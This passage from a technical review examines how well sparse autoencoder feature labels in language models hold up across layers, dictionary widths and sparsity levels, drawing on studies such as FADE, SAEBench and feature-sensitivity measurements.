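Ablation sizes don't show how well labels match effects at each depth. Puri and colleagues used FADE, the framework that steers a model and asks a judge whether the labeled concept appears, to evaluate labels for MLP neurons at layers 3, 12, 20 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B, but they scored SAE features only at layer 20.

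| Score | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Responsiveness | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

Layer 12 had the lowest scores for how well the labels matched the neurons' inputs. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 of its neurons by hand and found that many responded to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to write a short, accurate label. They cite a similar result for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures, so SAE features in the same layer might not be as hard to label.

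Faithfulness was lowest at layer 3 and highest at layer 25, but did not rise steadily, and the differences are too small to support a trend. Each score depends on 50 continuations per steering strength. A score of 0.009 amounts to less than half an extra continuation containing the concept, and 0.025 to slightly more than one. Since the formula takes the best result across several strengths, chance alone could produce scores of this size.

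Two choices in the procedure make layers even harder to compare. Puri and colleagues tuned their labelling method on layer 20, which may have raised that layer's input scores, and they suspect that this also biased the layer's faithfulness score. FADE requires a clarity score of 0.5 before the steering test, and many neurons at layer 12, where average clarity was 0.44, would have fallen short.

Faithfulness depends much more on the type of unit than on the layer. At layer 20, *Gemma Scope* features scored about 0.17 for faithfulness in most comparisons, roughly 15 times the average for neurons there. The neuron results are therefore poor evidence about how the faithfulness of SAE labels changes with depth.

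### Labels for SAE features at five depths

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested SAE features directly, at layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. They trained a language model to write a label from a feature's direction:

1. Insert the direction into an early layer of the labelling model, scaled to match the activation already there, and train the model to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels.
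2. Have it write several candidate labels for each of a new set of features.
3. Ask another language model to write texts that fit each candidate, and record the highest activation that these texts produce in the feature.
4. Train the labelling model to prefer the candidate with the highest activation over a weaker one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved model.

They scored the finished labels with the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which check whether a label matches what triggers the feature and how the feature affects the model's writing. A third score, *generative accuracy*, measures how reliably a language model can use the label to write texts that trigger the feature.

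All three scores were highest at layer 12, about 30% of the way through the model, and dropped at layer 20, the middle layer tested. He, Zhao and colleagues think features at intermediate layers are harder to put into words. In Puri and colleagues' study, neurons were also hardest to explain near the middle of the model. The two studies used different models and different units, so the agreement is only suggestive.

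From layer 29 to layer 37, the input score stayed above 80%, while the output score kept falling and reached its lowest value at layer 37. The labels for these deeper features still described what activated them well, but they described the features' effects less accurately.

This is compatible with the Gemma ablations, in which late features had the largest effects on token scores, because a feature's large effect can differ from the one its label suggests. For example, suppose a late feature fires on the word "New" in names of American cities and raises the score of "York". The label "the word *New* in city names" would do very well on the input test. But strengthening the feature would produce "York", and a judge looking for "New" might not count that as a success.

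The training method makes such disagreements more likely because it rewards a label only for activating the feature, not for correctly predicting the feature's effect. In a separate experiment on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of this training raised the input score by 20 percentage points but the output score by only 5. This is consistent with FADE's faithfulness test, in which word lists did better than trigger-based labels.

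The falling output score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The effects of deep features may be hard to describe, or they may be easy to describe by the words the features promote but not by what triggers the features. Repeating the test with output-based labels for the layer 37 features would help to distinguish the two. If the output score recovered, the problem would be the labelling method, not the depth of the features.

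The choice of layer can also matter more than the choice of labelling method. He, Zhao and colleagues compared five sources of labels at two layers of Gemma-2-27B. The output scores were between 61% and 68% at one layer and between 33% and 40% at the other. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the scores differed much less between the two layers they compared.

### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

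*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on depth and causal effects in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The experiment used SAE features to test the faithfulness of *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In chain-of-thought research, faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

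They first had each model answer a question directly, then had it answer after writing out its reasoning. They kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. At each layer, they applied the same SAE to both runs at the position of the answer and found the set $S$ of features active in both. They then removed these features from the direct run and measured the fall in the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$:

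$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P\Big(\hat{y} \,\Big|\, x - \sum_{j \in S} f_j d_j\Big)$$

A large $\Delta p$ means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning uses the same concepts as the direct answer.

When Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features that were active in only one of the runs, instead of the shared features, $\Delta p$ was close to zero, even when they matched the size of the change to the activation. Removing the most active features did slightly more damage than removing the shared ones. The shared set may therefore matter mainly because it contains most of the strongest features.

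In every model except Gemma-2-2B, $\Delta p$ often peaked in the middle-to-late layers rather than the last ones. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the peak was at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly format the answer and choose the next token, so they do less with the concepts used in the reasoning.

The shape of the curve depended on the model:

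- In the Qwen3 models, $\Delta p$ was high at most layers, with a dip in the first half. On LogiQA, the dip came about 44% of the way through the 1.7B model and 23% of the way through the 8B model.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, $\Delta p$ was concentrated in a few groups of layers, such as 18 to 20 and 23 to 25 on LogiQA. It could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers.
- In Gemma-2-9B, the pattern depended on the task. $\Delta p$ fell in the late layers on multiple-choice questions, but in the early layers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

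Each model family also has its own SAE suite, so these differences may not come from the models alone. Even within a suite, if the SAE at some layer captures less of the activation, researchers can remove less there. The part it misses stays in the stream and can still support the answer, which would lower $\Delta p$ at that layer.

The curves show that the causal effect of a group of features can rise and fall several times between the first layer and the last, so a steady trend for single-token features may not extend to features involved in answering a question. These results bear only indirectly on feature labels, because the calculation of $\Delta p$ doesn't use any.

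Wang and colleagues looked at labels only in a few case studies. In one, Gemma-2-9B answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art. The shared features in early layers had labels related to the topic, including one for Chinese names and cultural terms in the Latin alphabet. Labels in later layers were more abstract or about evaluating answers. $\Delta p$ dropped at layers 16 and 25, where the labels had little to do with the question. One would expect this drop if the labels were accurate and irrelevant features contributed little to the answer, but a single example can't rule out coincidence.

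Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers who need one number per model use either the highest $\Delta p$ at any layer or the average across layers. Chance inflates the highest value, as it does FADE's maximum across steering strengths, and a model with more layers has more chances to produce a high one. The average avoids most of this bias but would hide a pattern like Llama's, where a few layers account for much of the effect. Neither number shows which layer has the most accurate labels.

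## Dictionary width

At a fixed L0, a wider dictionary usually lets the SAE match the activation more closely, because it has more directions to choose from even though it can use no more of them on each token. The effect of width on labels is harder to predict. A wider dictionary has many more features, so it can explain more of the model as a whole even if the average label gets worse. Evidence about the average label is therefore not enough to decide whether a wide dictionary is worth having.

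### How far width improves reconstruction

Gao and colleagues (2024), who trained the GPT-4 SAE with 16 million features, fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of SAEs of many sizes. With the number of active features fixed, it has the form

$$E(M) = A\,M^{-b} + C$$

where $M$ is the width and $A$, $b$ and $C$ are constants for that number of active features. The first term shrinks by the same proportion every time the width doubles. If $b$ were 0.15, for example, a dictionary four times as wide would reduce it by 19%. $C$ is an error that no increase in width removes.

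Engels and colleagues later found a similar floor when they separated the linearly predictable part of the error (linear error) from the rest (nonlinear error). At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, as one would expect if linear error contains features that a narrower SAE has no room for. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and half of that is nonlinear, extra width alone can't bring the unexplained variance much below 10%. They reduced the nonlinear error somewhat by also using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers, so the floor depends on the method.

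### How a true-sounding label becomes false

Better reconstruction doesn't always come from new concepts. A wider dictionary can also divide up concepts that a narrower one already had, which can make labels less accurate. *SAEBench* illustrates this with a feature for words that start with S:

1. A narrow dictionary has one feature that fires on "sun", "silver" and "short". Its label is "words that start with S".
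2. A wider dictionary has room for another feature, for the word "short". At first, both features fire on that word.
3. Since "short" always starts with S, the general feature adds nothing that the specific one couldn't supply. During training, the direction of the "short" feature shifts until it includes the "starts with S" direction.
4. The general feature stops firing on "short", although it still fires on "sun" and "silver". This is *feature absorption*.
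5. As the dictionary gets wider, more S-words get features of their own, and the general feature has more exceptions. If specific features take over all of its words, only they remain. This is *feature splitting*.

An SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by representing two pieces of information with one feature. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" with a vector of length 1, and the rest of its information about "short" with another vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the sum of the two vectors exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty falls by 29% and the number of active features falls from two to one.

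When absorption reduces the number of latents needed to represent an input, a TopK SAE can use the free slot for another feature. This can improve reconstruction at a fixed L0 and may explain part of the benefit of width.

Two labels are now misleading. "Words that start with S" fits every passage where the general feature fires, so checking only those passages would not reveal the problem. Someone who sees that the feature does not fire on "short" would wrongly conclude that the model has no information there about the first letter. The label "the word *short*" is incomplete, because ablating that feature also removes the first-letter information. If the model were spelling the word, the ablation could cause an error that someone relying on the label would not expect.

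Rewording the general label may not help, because the exceptions can be arbitrary. *SAEBench* describes a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses the other 5% with no obvious pattern, so an accurate label would have to list the missed words.

### Why training favours absorption

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) explains splitting and absorption as consequences of the training objective. He studies the standard objective with an L1 penalty and asks which features can coexist when no small change to their activations would lower the loss.

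For two features, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, $z_2$ the activation of feature 2 and $m_2$ its average activation over all tokens. The condition is then that

$$-\cos\theta \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2}{m_2} - 1 \;\text{ on tokens where feature 1 is off}$$

and the same must hold with the features swapped. The quantity on the right is $-1$ when feature 2 is off and positive when its activation is above average.

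Sparse features that fire independently meet this condition easily. When one is off, the other is sometimes off too and sometimes well above its average. The range then runs from $-1$ to 1, so any angle is allowed.

A general feature and a separate, more specific one can't meet the condition together. Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "short". Whenever "starts with S" is off, "short" is too, so the only value in the range is $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two features must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a complete "starts with S" feature and a separate "short" feature.

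Absorption avoids this conflict by restricting the general feature to S-words other than "short", so it can be off while the "short" feature is on. Splitting avoids it by replacing the general feature with specific ones that never fire together. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the other specific ones".

By the same reasoning, splitting should continue as dictionaries grow. Whenever an SAE uses two features with different directions to reconstruct an activation, a single feature aligned with that activation could do it with a lower L1 penalty. With enough features, the best solution assigns one to each distinct direction in the data. Such an SAE could reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1 but, as *SAEBench* points out, would offer no meaningful insight into the model. Real SAEs are far from this limit. The widest in *SAEBench*'s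 suite have about 65,000 features and were trained on 500 million tokens.

Dorrell checked the condition on the res-jb SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On text from the same source as the SAE's training data, none of about 14 million pairs of features violated it. Violations appeared when he ran the SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. In code, one feature fired on nested indentation, but only when a broader whitespace feature was also active. On ordinary web text, the indentation feature had fired on islands and beaches, so a label based on that text would badly misdescribe what activates it in code.

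This test supports the theory but doesn't prove that the objective causes every gap in a feature's activity. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and Dorrell derived it for an idealised SAE whose encoder can produce any non-negative activations. Most recent suites use TopK or JumpReLU in place of an L1 penalty. The same pressure probably applies to them, because they also benefit from using one feature where two would otherwise fire.

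### Whether there is a right size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found it only partly true that a wide SAE dictionary keeps the features of a narrower one and adds more. This would be fully true if SAE features were natural units of the model's computation.

Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others were versions of features it already had and could replace them. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, to see whether those directions had simpler components. A feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the features of large ones could often be broken down further.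 On this view, no width is canonical, and the best choice depends on how much detail the researcher needs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they assume that a fixed set of basic features exists and that each input uses only a few of them. They prove that, with suitable sparsity, larger dictionaries recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. The proof also covers hierarchies, so a large enough SAE should recover both "starts with S" and "short". A general feature could disappear at a moderate width and return at a larger one.

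The test of the theory used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4K dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary from 8K to 131K. For three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was highest at 65K or 131K. In some cases, a general feature became harder to find as width increased, then easier again.

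The two theories disagree partly because they study different objectives. Dorrell's L1 penalty grows with every activation, so replacing two features with one always lowers it. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active features and then minimise reconstruction error alone. If the cap allows both the general and the specific feature to be active, the SAE gains nothing by turning one of them off. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that endless splitting may not be inevitable, but they have not yet shown the same recovery in the residual stream of a model that generates text.

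The 70% figure is also compatible with the findings of Leask and colleagues, because most features in a small dictionary can persist at larger widths even if many of the features added later are combinations or subdivisions of existing ones.

### Eight metrics at three widths

*SAEBench* has the broadest controlled comparison of widths. Its team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs have widths of 4K, 16K and 65K, with L0 targets from 20 to 640. All were trained on the same text in the same order, which removes many of the differences found between public suites.

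The table summarises the trends with width, using averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. It groups six of the seven designs together because the Matryoshka SAE often behaved differently.

| Metric | Question it asks | Six other designs | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the reconstruction preserve the model's predictions? | Generally improves | Generally improves |
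| Automated interpretability | Can a judge use the label to tell which passages activate the feature? | Generally improves | Generally improves |
| Absorption | Do the main first-letter features fire on every word they should? | Worsens | Worsens slightly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does ablating a few features remove an unwanted cue and nothing else? | Worsens for most | Generally improves |
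| Sparse probing | Can one feature detect a given concept? | Little difference | Little difference |

There are three other metrics. RAVEL tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still name French as its language. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the features for one category affects only the classifier for that category. Unlearning suppresses features linked to hazardous biology and measures whether the model answers fewer questions on that subject correctly without losing other knowledge. The team reports that most designs got worse with width on concept detection and on separating concepts, but the only metrics it singles out are absorption and spurious correlation removal. The unlearning scores are weak evidence because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one suitable test set.

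The absorption score relies on a linear classifier trained to recognise a word's first letter from the activation. The direction $p$ that this classifier uses serves as a reference for how the model represents the letter. If $A$ is the contribution of the absorbing features along $p$, and $B$ is the contribution of the main first-letter features, then

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + B}$$

on words where absorption occurs, and zero elsewhere. In the earlier calculation, the general feature contributes nothing on "short" and the specific one contributes 1, so the score for that word is 1. If the general feature fired weakly and contributed 0.25, while the specific feature supplied 0.75, the score would be 0.75. The final score is an average over all words whose first letter the classifier gets right.

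An earlier version of the metric, from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), also required that ablating the absorbing feature affect the model's spelling. *SAEBench* dropped this requirement because the effect vanishes in later layers, once the model has moved the first-letter information to the token where it makes its prediction. The new score works at any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

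Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier trained on biased data. For example, all the professors in the training biographies may be men and all the nurses women, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. The test ablates the features most closely tied to gender and then measures accuracy on balanced data:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased classifier} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

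If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. Splitting would make the test harder, because ablating a few features doesn't remove gender information that is spread over many narrow ones.

*SAEBench* varied the number of ablated features and still found that most designs did worse at larger widths. The decline therefore doesn't seem to occur only because the usual 20 ablated features are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. The paper suggests that splitting or absorption may be responsible, but it doesn't isolate either cause.

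Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, regardless of width. The average feature in a wider dictionary fires on fewer of those tokens, so some of the wider dictionaries' faults could come from insufficient training. This is a less likely explanation for absorption, because the team had found that absorption increased during training in an earlier set of SAEs. More data might therefore have made it worse.

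Nominal width can also mislead, as it did in that earlier set. Its ReLU SAEs seemed to have little absorption, but with improved training, ReLU SAEs had the most of any design. The team attributes the original result to a large share of dead features, which never fire. If most of an SAE's 65,000 features are dead, its working dictionary is much smaller than its width suggests.

The effect of width may also depend on the layer. In the same earlier set, *SAEBench* found that wider dictionaries were always worse for sparse probing at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but results at layer 19 were mixed. Most of the later comparison uses a single layer of each model, so it can't show how widespread this interaction is.

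### Why interpretability and absorption can rise together

Automated interpretability improves with width in *SAEBench* despite the rise in absorption, most of which the interpretability test would miss. For each feature, a judge receives 14 new passages, four that activate the feature and ten random ones, and uses the label to predict which of them activate it.

An explanation of an absorbed feature is most likely to fail on passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. The test doesn't deliberately include such passages, and random text will rarely contain them when the concept is uncommon. Narrow features are also easier to recognise from a few examples. A feature that fires only on "short" should score very well, even if adding it has stopped the "starts with S" feature from firing on that word.

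The scores also have a high baseline, because a judge that always predicted "no activation" would be right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%. A feature that fires on very specific text could score well above this even if its label didn't describe the feature's effect on the output.

### How Matryoshka SAEs change the trend

A Matryoshka SAE orders its features into nested groups, from a small one up to the full dictionary, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group may have no room for a "short" feature, so its "starts with S" feature has to fire on "short" to keep that group's error low. Larger groups can add more specific features without replacing the general one.

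The results fit this explanation. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs with a width of 65K and L0 in the usual range scored best on several tests of concept detection and separation, and their advantage over other designs grew with width. The margin was 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, so a researcher choosing a dictionary by loss recovered alone would have rejected the design with the least absorption.

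Matryoshka SAEs did not show this advantage in removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* suggests that a model this small may not represent professions and demographics well enough for the test to be meaningful.

### How reliably features fire

First letters make absorption easy to measure, but they are a narrow test case. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* covers features of any kind by asking how often a feature fires on new texts that resemble those that activate it:

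1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature, including its ten strongest.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new passages with the same properties.
3. Run the new passages through the model and record the share that activates the feature. This share is the feature's *sensitivity*.

The method uses no label, so a badly worded label can't lower the score, but it relies on the new passages being good matches. Human judges checked this by comparing 62 passages that failed to activate a feature with examples that did. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that activated the feature. Most failures therefore seem to occur because the feature doesn't activate when it should, not because of mistakes in the generated text. Passages with very little text before the trigger word failed more often, which may make some features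 look less sensitive than they are.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 65K features and 0.85–0.87 for those with 1M. On average, features missed about 7% of matching texts in the narrower dictionaries and about 14% in the wider ones.

Wider dictionaries contain more rare features, which might be less reliable for reasons unrelated to width. Reweighting the features so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing rates controlled for this, but sensitivity still fell with width. It also fell with width in all seven designs in the *SAEBench* suite, among SAEs with an L0 of about 80.

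This decline also occurred in Matryoshka SAEs, even though their absorption of first letters barely increases with width. Absorption may therefore not be the only reason features in wide dictionaries miss relevant text. Alternatively, Matryoshka SAEs may have more absorption for other concepts than for first letters.

The figures leave out many features, especially in wide dictionaries. The researchers kept a feature only if they could find 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and if at least 90% of those passages still activated it when shortened.

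| Width | Features excluded by the filter |
|---|---|
| 65K | 51.0% |
| 131K | 59.4% |
| 262K | 66.6% |
| 524K | 73.2% |
| 1M | 78.8% |

The sensitivity scores therefore cover about half of the features in the narrowest dictionaries and a fifth of those in the widest. The decline persisted when the researchers changed the 90% cut-off. Nobody knows how sensitive the rarest features are, and features that depend on long contexts are more likely to fail the filter, whether or not they are reliable on full-length text.

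Good labels don't guarantee high sensitivity. In one 1M dictionary, 1,347 of the features tested scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the matching texts, and 23 (about 2%) fired on no more than a fifth. Interpretability scores would not have identified these features.

### Labels for 16K and 65K dictionaries

Sensitivity depends only on when a feature fires. Puri and colleagues also tested how features affect the output in their comparison of *Gemma Scope* dictionaries of two widths at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They used FADE to score 1,000 random features from each dictionary, once with Neuronpedia's labels and once with labels from their own revised procedure.

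| Score | Revised labels, 16K | Revised labels, 65K | Neuronpedia labels, 16K | Neuronpedia labels, 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

All four scores were lower at 65K with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues conclude that having more features doesn't inherently make the labels match the features better. They suggest that a wide dictionary divides concepts so finely that the labelling model has trouble naming the exact concept.

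Clarity fell most, by 0.11 with the revised labels and 0.14 with Neuronpedia's. It measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature, so a vague label would lower it, as would a feature that misses some instances of its concept. Suppose a feature activates only on "short" in phrases about money, such as "short of cash". Many texts written from the label "the word *short*" would not activate it, although the label would still seem to fit the passages that activate it most. Responsiveness and purity, which use existing text, fell by no more than 0.07.

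This helps reconcile the results with *SAEBench*, where automated interpretability improved with width. Recognising a narrow feature's activating passages among random ones is easier than writing new text that meets its exact conditions for activating. The studies also used different layers and SAEs, so the difference in tests may explain only part of the disagreement.

The drop in faithfulness is small. A difference of 0.02 means that about one more continuation in 50 mentions the labeled concept. Clarity and responsiveness were lower at 65K, so fewer features probably passed FADE's cut-off for the steering test, and those that did may have had unusually good labels for that dictionary. The true difference could therefore be larger than the table shows.

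The dictionaries also differed in sparsity. The 16K SAE had an L0 of 71 and the 65K SAE had an L0 of 114, so Puri and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that width alone caused the decline.

Clarity depended at least as much on the labelling procedure as on width. At 65K, the revised procedure raised clarity from 0.29 to 0.46, a larger change than the difference between the two widths. The 65K dictionary with revised labels scored slightly higher on clarity than the 16K dictionary with Neuronpedia's labels. The revised procedure had a much smaller effect on faithfulness, which rose from 0.13 to 0.15 at 65K and stayed at 0.17 at 16K.

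### The average label and the whole dictionary

FADE and the sensitivity study both suggest that the average feature gets worse as dictionaries get wider. But these averages count every feature equally, so adding many mediocre features can lower them even if the good features remain. This is plausible because Peng and colleagues found that most features in their small dictionaries also appeared in the large ones. However, the reweighting in the sensitivity study suggests that the added rare features don't fully explain the decline, at least in how reliably features fire.

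The number of usable features can still grow as the dictionary widens. In the sensitivity study, the researchers sampled 2,500 features from each SAE, and an average of 1,144 passed the filter at 65K, compared with 485 at 1M. That scales to about 30,000 usable features in the full 65K dictionary and about 200,000 in the full 1M dictionary. A researcher looking for a feature for a particular concept would have almost seven times as many candidates at 1M, and they would be only slightly less reliable on average.

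The number of features in the dictionary matters less when explaining a single prediction, because at an L0 of 80, about 80 features are active per token at either width. If their labels are less accurate in the wider dictionary, the explanation can get worse even though the reconstruction improves. Averaging label scores equally across the dictionary doesn't reliably show whether this happens, because common features appear in many more explanations than rare ones. Weighting each label's score by how often its feature fires would better reflect the labels a reader sees.

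Loss recovered doesn't measure how much of the model the labels explain, because it is calculated without them. A better test would remove every feature whose label fails a steering test, then measure how well the remaining features preserve the model's predictions at several widths and the same L0. If this fidelity still rose with width, the wider dictionary would explain more of the model even though its labels are less faithful on average. *SAEBench*, FADE and the sensitivity study don't include this measurement.

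## How many features are active and how often each one fires

The two meanings of sparsity, L0 and the firing rate of a single feature, can point in opposite directions. For the Qwen3-1.7B SAEs of He, Wang and colleagues, dividing L0 by width gives these average firing rates:

| Width | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.49% | 0.98% |
| 65K | 0.12% | 0.24% |

The 65K SAE at an L0 of 160 has twice as many active features per token as the 16K SAE at an L0 of 80, but its average feature fires half as often. A claim that sparser SAEs have better labels could therefore favour either one, depending on whether "sparser" means fewer active features per token or features that fire less often.

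### More active features, better reconstruction

A higher L0 lets the SAE combine more features on each token. In principle, the lowest possible error of an SAE that can use 160 features is no higher than that of one limited to 80, because it can leave the extra 80 at zero. But a person reading the explanation then has up to 160 labels to consider for each token.

In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the average variance explained across all 28 layers, but it generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The extra features probably add details that account for little of the variance but matter to later layers. As with massive activations, variance explained alone would not show the benefit.

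Two L0 values per width can show the direction of this effect but not where it levels off. The averages also don't show how much of the gain came from layers 2 to 4, where fidelity was lowest.

### Eight metrics, no single best L0

*SAEBench* covers L0 targets from about 20 to 640. Most earlier work stayed between 20 and 200, where researchers had found the most interpretable features. The table gives the general trends for seven of the eight metrics.

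| Metric | What happens as L0 rises |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Tends to get worse |
| Absorption | Falls, which is an improvement |
| RAVEL (editing one fact without changing others) | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Improves strongly, with the best scores above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Usually peaks between 20 and 200 |
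| Sparse probing | Often peaks at moderate values, but differences are small |

The team recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between different purposes. The disagreement between automated interpretability and RAVEL matters most for label faithfulness.

In the automated interpretability test, some of the passages the judge must recognise activate the feature only weakly. At a high L0, features probably have more weak activations on text only loosely related to their main concept, so their labels would help the judge less. This would lower the score even if the strongest activations were as easy to describe as at a lower L0.

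RAVEL intervenes on the language model. To make the model place Paris in Japan, RAVEL encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and learns which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the result and puts it back into the residual stream. The score averages how well this changes the country and how well it preserves other facts, such as the language.

A high L0 could help with both parts for different reasons. If the SAE represents country and language with separate features, it's easier to copy one without the other. But the edited activation also comes from the SAE's decoder, so a better reconstruction preserves more of the other facts even if the features are no better separated. RAVEL doesn't use labels, so an edit that needs dozens of features could score well even if no single label would have predicted its effect.

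The result for targeted probe perturbation is weaker evidence. *SAEBench* reports that SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights scored much lower than SAEs for the trained model on most metrics, but not on this one. The paper warns against comparing the two models directly, because the classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the random one. Even so, a high score doesn't establish that an SAE has found concepts the model learned.

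A high L0 doesn't improve scores on the conceptually similar test of removing spurious correlations, which the team calls confusing. The team suggests that a high L0 does better on the other two metrics because a very sparse code forces several concepts into each active feature.

### How too low an L0 merges concepts

An example with two concepts shows why this could happen. Suppose a model represents medicine by adding $(1, 0)$ to the residual stream and Latin by adding $(0, 1)$. Of 100 tokens, 60 are Latin medical terms, 20 are medical but not Latin, and 20 are Latin but not medical.

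An SAE has two features and can use only one per token ($K = 1$). It could learn the two true directions, or it could learn a merged direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$, along with $(1, 0)$. The squared errors are:

| Tokens | $x$ | Separate features | Merged feature and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 medical and Latin | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 20 medical only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 Latin only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
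| Average | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The merged dictionary has one-sixth of the error, so training would select it. At $K = 2$, training would select the separate features instead, because they reconstruct every token exactly. The merged dictionary still can't produce $(0, 1)$, which would require a negative activation.

The merged feature is most active on Latin medical terms, at 1.41, so a labelling model would probably call it "Latin medical terms". But it is also active on a Latin legal phrase, at 0.71. Ablating the feature on the legal phrase subtracts $(0.5, 0.5)$ and leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$. This removes only half of the Latin signal and pushes the medicine coordinate below zero, although the phrase has nothing to do with medicine. Someone relying on the label would not expect either effect.

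Merging pays off only if the concepts occur together often enough. If $q$ is the share of tokens with both concepts and $r$ is the share with Latin alone, the separate features have an average error of $q$ and the merged dictionary has an average error of $r/2$. Merging wins when

$$q > \frac{r}{2}$$

If the concepts were independent and each occurred on 1% of tokens, $q$ would be 0.0001 and $r/2$ about 0.005, so merging would increase the error about fiftyfold. The problem therefore depends on correlation when concepts are rare. Absorption requires a stricter relationship, in which one concept always implies the other.

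### Evidence that the right L0 matters

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value for a given model and training text, so researchers can't freely trade sparsity against reconstruction. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features, as in the example. They find that the SAE also mixes features when L0 is too high, because degenerate solutions become possible. Their proposed proxy metric finds the correct L0 in toy models whose true features are known.

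Independent support comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that SAEs should learn the same features every time researchers train them. They generated artificial activations from known directions, trained SAEs on them, and matched each learned direction $d_i$ with a different true direction $t_j$. Their recovery score is the average similarity under the best matching $M$:

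$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(d_i, t_j)|$$

where $n$ is the number of matched pairs. A score of 1 means that every learned direction in a pair lines up exactly with its true counterpart.

The simplest test had 16 true directions in an 8-dimensional space, and each of 50,000 samples used three of them. A TopK SAE with 16 features and the correct $K$ of 3 scored 0.97, while a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63.

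Song and colleagues also report that recovery falls if $K$ is too small, because the SAE represents concepts inconsistently. Recovery falls as well if $K$ is too large, because several sets of features can then fit the data about equally well. Reconstruction error does not reveal this second problem, since it keeps falling as $K$ increases.

Their theory helps explain the ambiguity at high $K$. Suppose some set of $2K$ feature directions is linearly dependent, so a weighted sum of them is zero. Moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different combinations, each of at most $K$ features, that produce the same activation, so the activation alone doesn't determine which combination is right. To guarantee a unique answer, every set of $2K$ directions must be linearly independent.

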